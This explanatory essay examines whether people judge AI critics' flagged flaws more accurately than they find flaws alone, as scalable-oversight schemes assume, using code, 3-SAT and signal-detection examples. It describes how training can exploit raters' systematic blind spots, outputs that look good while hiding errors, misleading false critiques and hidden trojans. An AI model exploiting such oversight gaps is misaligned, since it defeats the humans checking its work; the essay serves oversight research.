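# Finding flaws versus judging claimed flaws: the evidence on human accuracy

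## Finding a flaw and judging a claimed one

People who check work, such as code reviewers, journal referees and fact-checkers, look for mistakes themselves and also judge whether mistakes reported by others are real. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many plans for supervising AI systems have a machine search for mistakes and a person decide which reported ones are real. These plans assume that people judge reported mistakes more accurately than they find mistakes themselves.

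The Python 3 function below illustrates the difference. It should return the average of any list of numbers, or 0 if the list is empty.

```python
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        total = total + n
    return total / len(numbers)
```

Suppose a program averages a list of numbers by adding them in a loop and dividing the total by the length of the list. A reader asked what, if anything, is wrong with it has to think up cases that might cause trouble, such as negative numbers, a single entry or very large values, and has no clear point at which to stop. A second reader, told "this fails on an empty list" and asked whether that is true, has to check only that case. With an empty list, the loop never runs, so the total stays at 0. The length is also 0, so the last line divides 0 by 0 and the program stops with an error, as claimed.

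The defect in the program is a *flaw*, as is an invalid step in a proof or a false statement in an article. What counts as a flaw depends on what the work is for, so the same five lines might have been fine if nobody had cared about empty lists. The sentence "this fails on an empty list" is a *flag*, a claim that a particular flaw exists. A *critique* consists of one or more flags. The *critic* is the model or person that raises flags, and the *judge* is the person who decides whether to accept them.

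A *true flag* names a real flaw, and a *false flag* names one that is not real. False flags can be plausible. For example, someone might object that the function rounds down when every number in the list is whole, giving 1 as the average of 1 and 2. That would have been right in Python 2, but the result in Python 3 is 1.5, and a judge who learned the older version could easily accept the flag. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) call their models' false flags "hallucinated bugs" and warn that these could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

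To score a judge, researchers need to know which flags are true. One way is to use a *planted flaw*, which researchers insert on purpose. For example, they can take a correct version of the function, which checks for an empty list before dividing, and delete the check. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review.

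Judges of a machine's criticism may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. They might accept the rounding flag without trying the function on 1 and 2. They might also overlook a flaw because the machine didn't flag it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer at OpenAI and worry that teams will come to treat a review without flags as a guarantee of safety.

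### Four tasks

"Checking" is too vague a word for what the two readers did. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. To do this, they divided the work into tasks with fixed inputs and outputs, four of which are relevant here.

| Task | Name in Saunders and colleagues | Given | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
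| Producing the work | Base task | A question | An answer |
| Saying whether it is flawed | Critiqueability | The question and the answer | Yes or no |
| Naming the flaw | Critique | The question and the answer | A criticism in words |
| Judging a named flaw | Helpfulness | The question, the answer and the criticism | Yes or no |

Their worked example uses a story about a quiet king who does all the chores himself. The question asks for the story's setting, and the answer places it in a medieval kingdom. The answer is flawed, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. To judge this critique, a person needs to look for signs of a game in the story, which ends with the words "Minecraft Steve". Someone who had to find the flaw unprompted would first have had to think of video games.

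People can often tell that a piece of work is flawed without being able to name the flaw. Saunders and colleagues compare this to telling cats from dogs, which anyone can do at a glance, though hardly anyone can explain why a particular photograph shows a cat and not a dog. A verdict can also be right for a reason unrelated to the flaw. They suggest that a model might identify which of their contractors wrote a summary from its style, and predict that it was flawed because that contractor's summaries often were. When a critic flags a specific flaw, the judge has a claim to check.

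The label "helpfulness" can mislead because Saunders and colleagues define the task as deciding whether a critique is "valid and helpful", which combines two questions. A flag can be true and still not worth raising. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's private research notebook. From here on, judging a flag means deciding whether the claimed flaw is real, regardless of how much it matters.

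### A narrower claim than the slogan

This section compares how accurately people name flaws with how accurately they judge flaws already named. That comparison is easy to confuse with the popular slogan that verification is easier than generation. Jan Leike, who worked on the critique research at OpenAI, argues for the slogan in his essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He points out that sports fans can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours or more to write, while its reviewers spend about twelve hours on it in total. Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is far easier than telling whether a file contains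 one.

These examples all compare producing something with assessing it, and none of them bears directly on whether a person told of a specific defect can tell if it is there. The slogan treats verification as the easy task, but "verification" there usually includes searching for flaws, which is the harder task when the comparison is with judging a claimed flaw. Trębacz and colleagues use the word this way when they write that verification can take fewer computing resources than generation. Their verifier is a model that looks for bugs in a proposed code change and uses less computing than the model that wrote the change, so their claim is about machines naming flaws. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists other meanings of the "generation-verification gap" in research on language models, including the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list, and the difference in computing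 effort between solving a problem and checking a solution.

Either the slogan or the narrower claim can hold without the other. Leike considers code that nobody dares run before reviewing it, because it may contain a hidden trojan. Rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding the trojan, so the slogan fails. Yet if a critic pointed to the line containing the trojan, the reviewer's decision might still be simple. In other cases, only the slogan holds. Most people can recognise a good historical essay far more easily than they could write one, but a reader without access to the archive cannot settle a claim that the essay misquotes an unpublished letter.

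Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, do make the narrower claim that criticising a critique should be easier than writing one. They reason that this follows if verification is easier than generation, because writing a critique is itself a kind of generation. For example, they say a long mathematical proof is hard to review directly, but a critique of it is more manageable to assess because the critic has already picked out the key steps. This is persuasive when the critic has picked the right steps. But if the critic flags a sound step, the judge has to establish that nothing is wrong with it, which may take as much mathematics as reviewing that step unaided.

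### Why supervision of AI depends on it

Developers train AI models partly on human ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline, a model writes several responses to the same request, and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. Further training then pushes the first model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Correctness affects this process only through the raters' judgements. If raters overlook the empty list, the faulty version of `average` is rated as highly as a correct one, or perhaps higher because it is shorter, and training reinforces the behaviour that produced it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the danger as outputs that "look good to humans but have errors we systematically fail to notice".

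The danger grows as models improve, because the remaining flaws are harder to see. McAleese and colleagues expect that even seasoned experts will soon be unable to assess some outputs reliably. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues write in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that people already find it difficult to check the facts in AI outputs. When a model acts as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps on a computer, the person checking it may have to read a record of every step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues saw participants miss small errors with large consequences in such records. Other AI systems now do much of the checking, but Shi, Christ and colleagues point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement", and they think humans are fast becoming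 the weak link.

*Scalable oversight* methods help people supervise AI on work they cannot easily evaluate alone. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. One proposed method is to use a critic. The critic searches the work for flaws, the person judges each one it flags, and the person's rating then reflects flaws they would have missed. Summaries and search results can also help, but a critique gives the person an especially clear decision, since each flag is either true or false. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in schemes of this kind. Training can exploit systematic errors in a way that it cannot exploit random ones.

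Critics are also in everyday use outside training. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 the same system handled more than 100,000 outside changes a day. They want the model to raise flags for which the following quantity is as large as possible:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

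P(correct) is the probability that the flag is true. The formula accounts for the judge's time and the damage done by false flags, but it has no separate term for the judge's mistakes. A developer who dismisses a true flag saves nothing, however good the critic was, and one who accepts a false flag may "repair" code that worked. Improving the critic does not determine how often people make these mistakes.

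### Where the assumption comes from

The idea of using AI to point out flaws to a human judge goes back at least to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They first describe tasks that people can demonstrate, such as classifying an image, and then tasks that people cannot perform but can judge on sight, such as a robot's backflip. Answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice are harder still. For these they imagine a system that both answers questions and points out flaws in the answers. But they add that "flaws themselves may be too hard to judge", because a claimed flaw can have flaws of its own.

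Their remedy is to let the argument continue. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most useful true information. In their example, the agents debate where someone should go on holiday, with one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and a judge who stopped there would accept the objection. The second then answers it by pointing out that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks.

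In the mathematical version of debate, a fast procedure H takes the person's place. With two moves, the first agent can win on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

that is, if there is some answer x such that, whatever objection y the opponent raises, H still decides in favour of x. The winner is by definition whoever H picks, so the formula leaves no room for a mistaken judge. Irving and colleagues are open about the distance between this and real people. The scheme rests on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical matter. Even where it does hold, a refutation only helps if the judge recognises it as one.

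In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their programme on the more general assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. They allow for exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where the answer alone gives the evaluator little to check. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. A judge told only that the program above has a bug would have to repeat the search, but one told that it fails on an empty list would not.

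Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modeling* for work too complex to evaluate directly. People train simpler assistants, then use them to evaluate a more capable system. To rate a fantasy novel without reading all of it, for example, a person might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and track character development. People train these assistants on ratings too, so the raters must be able to tell good assistance from bad. Leike and colleagues leave open whether an assistant's mistakes would lead to larger ones in the system it helps to train.

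Saunders and colleagues applied this to flaws. Their key assumption is that evaluating the assistance is simpler than evaluating the original work, and their example is that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". They support the assumption by analogy with complexity theory, in a scheme where people have "only to recognize critiques". They also name cases in which it could fail. A question about how to solve climate change may lead to economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change, so that no part of the problem is simple to judge. They add that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one.

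By 2025 the assumption appeared only as a passing remark in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where AI systems find and explain the subtle flaw and the human does "the relatively easier task of evaluating the highlighted flaws". The example is a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. A critic picks out a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether they defeat the contract's purpose. That is plausible if the fault lies within those lines, but a clause that looks broken by itself may be sound given a definition a thousand pages earlier. A judge who sees only the highlighted lines would wrongly accept the claimed flaw.

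## Why a claimed flaw may be easier to check than to find

Someone who calls a piece of work free of flaws makes a claim about every part of it:

for every part p of the work, p is sound

A reader can't be sure that a piece of work has no flaws without examining every part. "Line 6 is wrong" is a claim about one part, and if it is true, the work is flawed whatever the other lines contain. The critic has already done the searching, so the judge only has to look at line 6.

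Some parts also have to be correct in many different cases. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. Someone who tests it in order gets forty primes in a row and might reasonably stop there. If a critic says "try n = 40", the judge only has to calculate 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41 × 41 and so not prime. The number 40 is a *witness*, the checkable evidence given with a flag. A witness can also be an input that crashes a program, or a passage from a source that contradicts an article.

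So a flag may help by narrowing the area the judge has to examine and, if it includes a witness, by replacing an open-ended examination with a finite check. In principle this works even for flaws that no judge could have found. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People labelling code as secure or insecure would all miss it, but they might be able to confirm it once a critic described it.

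### Two small examples

A 3-SAT puzzle has variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses with three conditions each. The aim is to choose values so that at least one condition holds in every clause. Below, "¬a" means a is false, and "∨" means "or".

```
1. ( a ∨  b ∨  d)
2. (¬a ∨  c ∨  d)
3. (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨  d)
4. ( a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d)
5. (¬a ∨  b ∨  d)
6. ( b ∨  c ∨ ¬d)
```

Suppose someone proposes that a and c are true while b and d are false. A judge who is told that clause 5 fails has to look up three values. ¬a, b and d are all false, so the clause fails and the proposal is wrong. A reader who isn't told this would check four sound clauses before reaching the bad one, and would have to check all six before approving a correct proposal. Producing a correct proposal is harder still. Making b true repairs clause 5 but breaks clause 3, whereas making d true satisfies all six clauses. The number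 of possible combinations grows from 16 with four variables to about 10³⁰ with a hundred.

Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise answers to puzzles like this one by naming a clause that fails. They also trained models to criticise answers to six-digit addition problems. One of their examples gives 1505629 as the sum of 505579 and 900050, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. To check this, the judge adds 5 and 9 in that column and gets 14, which puts a 4 there as long as nothing carries over from the column to its right. That column contains only two zeros, so it can't produce a carry. Two columns are therefore enough to confirm the critique, and the correct sum is 1405629.

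These examples show how the argument works, but they are weak evidence that it holds in general. Saunders and colleagues chose their artificial tasks partly because critiques would be easier to evaluate than answers. They also replaced the human judge with a program that had access to the truth, so these tasks could not show whether bad critiques mislead people.

The saving varies even among these tasks. One task uses multiple-choice questions about a text, and one question asks how many tips the writer gives. The answer is three, and the critique is that it should be two. The judge has to go back to the text and count the tips, just as they would to answer the question.

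### How far complexity theory supports the argument

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Saunders and colleagues borrow from it by treating the human as a computer limited to quick computations and the AI model as a computer without limits. A computation is quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those, such as 3-SAT, for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make checking sometimes much easier than solving, but nobody has proved it.

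The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example of an answer that seems hard to find but is easy to check in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He imagines searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a computer can easily check a proposed group by looking at its 44,850 pairs of people.

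P versus NP is about the difference between finding the group and checking it, whereas a flag such as "these two people aren't friends" reduces the check from 44,850 pairs to one. Complexity theory counts both checks as quick, so it treats this saving as minor, though a human judge would care about it. The analogy fits better when the work is a claim about a huge number of cases, such as "this program never crashes", and the flaw is an input that causes a crash. Finding that input may require a vast search, but confirming it takes one run of the program.

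In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare two tasks that resemble finding and judging flaws: analysis, which has to discover true statements about a program, and verification, which has to check statements that someone supplies. They formalize the common belief that analysis is harder and prove it. But they also prove a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for settling non-trivial questions about what programs do, so being given a statement doesn't guarantee that anyone can check it.

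Whether P equals NP also doesn't necessarily determine how hard problems are to solve in practice. Fortnow is confident that P and NP differ, though he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. The two could also differ while existing software handles the problems people care about well.

The exponential time hypothesis, refuted in October 2026, is an example. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows roughly as n log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it.

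The result leaves P versus NP open, and Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem. It also doesn't make actual 3-SAT puzzles easier. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A defence of human oversight that relied on the hypothesis would lose a premise, but the judge's work would stay the same.

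Worst-case computation doesn't describe human attention well. A computer that scans six thousand clauses for a broken one will find it, but a person will probably skip some. Flagging a clause may therefore help people more than the theory suggests. However, people can also misread a clause or give in to a confident critic, which the checker in the theory never does. The theory helps explain why judging a claimed flaw takes less work than finding one, but it can't predict how often judges are right.

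### What a flag supplies

A flag can include a location, a type of flaw and a witness, and these save different amounts of work. In the `average` function from the previous section, the location is the last line, the type is division by zero, and the witness is the empty list. A reader who knows only the location still has to think of what could go wrong there. A reader who knows only the type can look for divisions, which is easy in a five-line function but slow in a program with thousands of divisions. The witness is enough by itself, because the reader can run the function on an empty list without knowing where or why it fails.

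Saunders and colleagues asked the contractors who wrote critiques for their summarisation task to be specific and to raise one issue at a time, and discouraged remarks like "This answer could be better", which don't identify a particular flaw to check.

Some witnesses leave the judge much more to do than others. The table runs from the least work to the most.

| What the flag offers | Example | Work left to the judge |
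|---|---|---|
| A failing test | A test that runs `average` on an empty list | Run the test and decide whether it expects the right result |
| A counterexample | n = 40 for the prime-number claim | Do the calculation and make sure the claim covers that case |
| A quoted source | A court record that gives a different date from the article | Find the passage, read around it and decide whether to trust the source |
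| A claimed gap in reasoning | "Step 7 doesn't follow from step 6" | Try to construct the missing argument |
| A claimed bad design | "This program should store its data differently" | Compare the design with alternatives and guess what users will need later |

A failing test proves that the code and the test conflict, but the judge still has to decide which is wrong. For example, a critic who expects Python 2 rounding could write a test that requires `average` to return 1 for the numbers 1 and 2, and correct Python 3 code would fail it.

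The judge can confirm in a minute that a quotation appears in the source, but a later sentence may reverse its meaning, or the source may be wrong.

The claimed flaws in the last two rows have hardly any witnesses. If a critic claims that a step in a proof doesn't follow, the judge has to attempt the step, and failure may only mean that the judge isn't a good enough mathematician. If the critic claims that a design is bad, competent judges may understand everything and still disagree, because the answer depends on which future changes they consider likely.

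The order is only approximate. Some tests take days to run, and some gaps are obvious as soon as someone points them out.

### Flaws that resist the argument

We have assumed that the flaw is in one place, but sometimes it lies in how several parts fit together. One part of a program may report distances in metres while another reads them as feet, though each is correct by itself. A flag that names both parts is especially valuable for flaws like this. A contract with a hundred clauses contains 4,950 pairs that could conflict, but someone checking a flag that names two clauses has to compare only those two.

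The advantage of checking over finding shrinks as the reader has to look in more places. An article may mislead through its selection of facts even though every sentence in it is true. To judge a claim that it does, a reader has to read the whole article and also know what it left out. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that heuristic or statistical arguments can often be correct but hard to justify explicitly, and a critic's grounds for calling an article slanted may also be sound but hard to spell out. A long argument can even be wrong without anyone being able to say which step fails.

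Omissions are harder to check because "this is missing" is again a claim about every part of the work. The contractors who criticised summaries for Saunders and colleagues sometimes highlighted passages as evidence. They highlighted errors in the summary itself, but for an omission they had to highlight the source text, because the summary contained nothing to point to. Someone judging a claimed omission has to read the highlighted passage and then check that the point appears nowhere in the summary. This is quick when the summary is a few sentences long, but the same check on a contract of several thousand pages would be slow. Some omissions are easy to demonstrate, though. The `average` function lacks a check for empty lists, and running it on an empty list shows this.

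A flag may also point to the right place and still not help a judge who lacks the knowledge to assess it. If a critic says that a treatment plan combines two drugs that are dangerous together, a pharmacist may confirm it at once, but most people couldn't tell from the drug names. A quotation from a prescribing guide would help, because the judge could then check the claim by reading the quotation instead of needing to know pharmacology. But the judge would be relying on the guide, and would have to notice if its warning applied only to higher doses or to other patients.

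### Rejecting a false flag

When a claimed flaw comes with a good test case, a judge can often reject a false claim as easily as they could accept a true one. For example, if someone claims that `average` rounds down, the judge can run it on 1 and 2 and reject the claim when it returns 1.5.

Without a witness, rejecting a flag can take much more work. A judge can accept the flag "there is an error in step 7" after finding one error there, but can reject it only after ruling out every error the step might contain. Rejecting the flag therefore means making the same kind of claim as "this work has no flaw", but about a smaller piece of work.

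Judging a claimed flaw can take much more work than claiming it. The sum of 444445 and 555555 is 1000000. Suppose a critic objects that the sixth digit from the right should be 9 instead of 0. The objection seems right, since 4 + 5 is 9. To see that it is false, the judge has to start at the right-hand end, where 5 + 5 makes 10, and follow the carried 1 through every column to the sixth. This means redoing the whole sum, while the critic needed to look at only one column. In the earlier addition example, looking at the neighbouring column was enough.

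A failed test doesn't always disprove a claimed flaw. Suppose a critic claims that a program loses data when two people save a file at the same moment, and supplies a test, which the program passes. The flaw may still be real and the test's timing slightly off, so the judge can dismiss the test without yet rejecting the claim.

Accepting a claimed flaw is sometimes harder than rejecting it. If a critic claims that a proof has a gap, the judge can show the claim is false by supplying the missing argument. If the gap is real, the judge may spend a long time looking for an argument that doesn't exist. A judge with limited time therefore needs a rule for claims they can't settle. Accepting every claim they can't refute lets in plausible false ones, while rejecting every claim they can't confirm discards true ones. A second critic could challenge the claim, but the judge would then have to assess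 that challenge too.

### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the claim that checking a solution is in general easier than producing one. He argues that people who take this claim from P versus NP have been thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that it is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

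Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal described earlier, replied that the intuition comes from ordinary experience. Like Leike, he gave the example of reviewing papers, and added that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Someone who receives a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would need very precise instruments to check its height, but could just ask for a taller one. Similarly, a supervisor can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

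Wentworth answered that this does not hold against an adversary, who will look for work that seems fine to the supervisor but isn't. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

So far Wentworth and Christiano were arguing about whole works. Wentworth's points give supervisors a reason to want a critic, but they don't show that people would misjudge what the critic reports. Christiano drew the same distinction between finding a flaw and checking a claimed one. He wrote that an attacker can hide a security hole in one place while the defender has to watch everywhere, but that confirming "a correct claim" that the hole exists is easy in practice. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which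 programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

The halting example does apply to one kind of flag, such as "this program never finishes when the input is 0". If that flag is true, running the program can't confirm it, because however long a judge waits, they can't rule out that the program will stop later. A critic could sometimes show that the program returns to an earlier state and must therefore repeat itself forever, but some programs run forever without repeating a state. If the flag is instead "this program crashes when the input is 0" and it is true, a judge who runs the program will eventually see the crash.

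Wentworth also argued that if people couldn't confirm certain real flaws even with help, they would mostly not notice that such flaws existed, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that one lawyer can expose a real problem in the other's case without the jurors being able to tell. Another commenter objected that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as the court explaining the criteria badly or the jurors ignoring them. The jury example doesn't separate these causes, so it is suggestive at most.

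Christiano replied to the worry about unnoticed examples that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, or a hundred hours, to confirm, and can work in areas where the truth becomes known. If Alice says that a system is vulnerable and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. This answer works well for software, where a successful attack is about the strongest evidence a judge could want. It helps less with essays or long-term plans, where flaws can't be demonstrated in a comparable way.

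Another commenter in the discussion agreed that a specific problem is usually easy to confirm, but added from experience that a known bug can be hard to reproduce reliably. The same commenter doubted that repeatedly fixing whatever the AI points out would ever establish that nothing is left to fix. That seriously limits what a critic can do for a supervisor, but it doesn't mean the judge is less accurate on each flag. Someone else suggested that the discussion involved two compatible claims: doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and picking out a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. Both are probably true, but only the second concerns flags.

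Christiano's evidence for that claim can't show how the same laypeople would respond to a confident but false allegation that a program contains an attack, because the contest entries contained real attacks. Alice's demonstration has a similar limit. If she tries to break in and fails, the system may be secure, or she may need more time.

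## How the gap is measured

Comparing finding flaws with judging flags requires five numbers, and an invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose a company has 1,000 short programs to review, of which 100 contain one flaw each and 900 are sound. Reviewers working alone find 30% of the flaws and wrongly report flaws in 5% of the sound programs. The company then adds a critic, which flags 70% of the flaws but also falsely flags half of the sound programs. Reviewers accept 85% of the true flags and 40% of the false ones.

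| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided detection rate (D) | Share of flaws that people find without any flag | 30 of 100, or 30% |
| Recall | Share of existing flaws that the critic flags | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Precision | Share of the critic's flags that are true | 70 of 520, or 13% |
| True-flag acceptance (H) | Share of true flags that judges accept | 59.5 of 70, or 85% |
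| False-flag acceptance (F) | Share of false flags that judges accept | 180 of 450, or 40% |

The counts are averages, so they needn't be whole numbers.

### Why D and H can't simply be compared

Guessing raises H much more than D, so a D of 30% and an H of 85% do not mean that people are almost three times as good at judging flaws as at finding them. Guessing in an open search finds almost no flaws. Judging is a yes-or-no question, so someone who tossed a coin would accept half of the true flags, and someone who accepted every flag without reading it would score an H of 100%.

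D and H may also cover different flaws, since critics and people may both find the obvious ones. If all 30 flaws that the reviewers found on their own were among the 70 that the critic flagged, D for those 70 would be 43%.

F exposes the judge who accepts everything, because that judge accepts every false flag too. Balanced accuracy combines the two rates:

balanced accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true flags accepted and the share of false flags rejected. It is 72.5% in the example, while accepting every flag, rejecting every flag and tossing a coin all score 50%. For the unaided reviewers, replacing H with D and F with their 5% rate of wrongly condemning sound programs gives 62.5%. Using this measure reduces the gap from 55 percentage points to 10.

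### Telling flags apart and being willing to accept them

Two judges can be equally good at telling true flags from false ones and still accept different numbers of them, because one demands more evidence. Signal detection theory separates the ability from the demand for evidence. It assumes that each flag leaves the judge with an impression of how strong the case for a flaw is. The impressions left by false flags form a bell curve, and those left by true flags form another of the same width, centred higher up. The judge accepts every flag whose impression is above some threshold. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

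d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

In the example, judges accept 40% of false flags, so their threshold is 0.25 standard deviations above the centre of the false-flag curve. They accept 85% of true flags, so the same threshold is 1.04 standard deviations below the centre of the true-flag curve. The distance between the centres, d′, is therefore 0.25 + 1.04 = 1.29. A judge who couldn't tell the two kinds of flag apart would have a d′ of 0.

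For the unaided reviewers, z(30%) − z(5%) is −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12, which is not much lower. On this measure, most of the difference between 30% and 85% comes from how readily people condemn a program. If the reviewers had condemned 40% of the sound programs, the theory predicts that they would also have condemned 81% of the flawed ones. But they might still have been unable to say what was wrong with many of the flawed programs, so d′ works best for comparing people who answer the same yes-or-no question.

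A judge who sees only ten true flags may well accept all ten, and z(100%) is infinite. A standard correction, given in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), adds a half to the number accepted and one to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

Thresholds do move in practice, sometimes without a detectable change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Those who received its recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, but neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

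Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw a larger shift in *Beyond Accuracy*, where AI models did the judging. The models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which came with an account of how another model had supposedly verified them. As these accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The models caught nearly all the bad recommendations throughout, so a test with only bad ones would have shown almost no shift.

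A judge's best threshold depends on how many flags are false and how much each mistake costs. Adapted to flags, the rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* is to accept a flag when the evidence is more likely under a true flag than under a false one by at least this factor:

(false flags / true flags) × (cost of accepting a false flag / cost of rejecting a true flag)

In the example, false flags outnumber true ones by 450 to 70, or 6.4 to 1. If both mistakes were equally bad, judges with a d′ of 1.29 should accept only about 21% of true flags and 2% of false ones. Accepting 85% of true flags and 40% of false ones makes sense only if missing a flaw is roughly ten times as bad as condemning a sound program. H can therefore be low because judges are sensibly cautious about a poor critic.

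### What the critic changes

The judges accept 59.5 true flags. If they also find 30% of the 30 flaws that the critic missed, that adds 9, so they catch about 68 flaws instead of 30. But false flags lead them to condemn 180 sound programs, compared with 45 for unaided reviewers. If they also wrongly condemn 5% of the sound programs without flags, the total rises to about 202.

Only about a quarter of the flags they accept are true. With p for the critic's precision, the share is

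pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

which here is 59.5 out of 239.5. The judges reject most false flags, but there are so many that the remaining ones still outnumber the true flags they accept.

A more precise critic changes this a great deal, even if the judges are no better. In the table, H stays at 85% and F at 40%, but the share of sound programs that are falsely flagged drops from half to 5%. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also reported more false ones, so in the last column recall is assumed to fall to 50% as precision rises.

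| | No critic | Original critic | Fewer false flags | Fewer false flags, lower recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flags raised | – | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| False flags raised | – | 450 | 45 | 45 |
| Critic's precision | – | 13% | 61% | 53% |
| Accepted flags that are true | – | 25% | 77% | 70% |
| Flaws caught | 30 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 57.5 |
| Sound programs condemned because of a flag | – | 180 | 18 | 18 |
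| Sound programs condemned in total | 45 | 202.5 | 60.8 | 60.8 |

Many companies would prefer the critic in the last column to the original, although it catches 11 fewer flaws. In practice, H and F would probably change, because judges who learn that most flags are true are likely to accept more flags, both true and false. Under the threshold rule, they should accept more.

### A design that would settle the question

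A convincing experiment would start with a set of flawed and sound items whose status the researchers have established without relying on the participants. For code they might use thorough tests, and for essays a separate panel of experts. They would then assign people at random to see each item in one of these conditions:

- **Unaided:** the person sees the item alone, says whether it is flawed and names the flaw.
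- **True flag:** the person sees a flawed item with a flag that names its flaw, and accepts or rejects the flag.
- **False flag:** the person sees an item with a flag that names a flaw it doesn't have, and accepts or rejects the flag.

Nobody would see the same item twice, since they might remember it. Everyone would come from the same pool and have the same amount of time, so that D and H are measured on similar people working on the same flaws. The false flags would need to be as detailed and confident as the true ones, or judges could tell them apart by style. Some should also point to the wrong flaw in a flawed item, because a judge who accepts such a flag is right that the item is flawed but wrong about why. Chen and colleagues checked for this by recording whether each model that rejected a bad recommendation named the requirement that the recommendation broke.

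Judging would have a clear advantage if people with flags did better on the flawed items than people without flags, and no worse on the sound ones. If they did better on the flawed items but worse on the sound ones, whether judging had an advantage would depend on d′ and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

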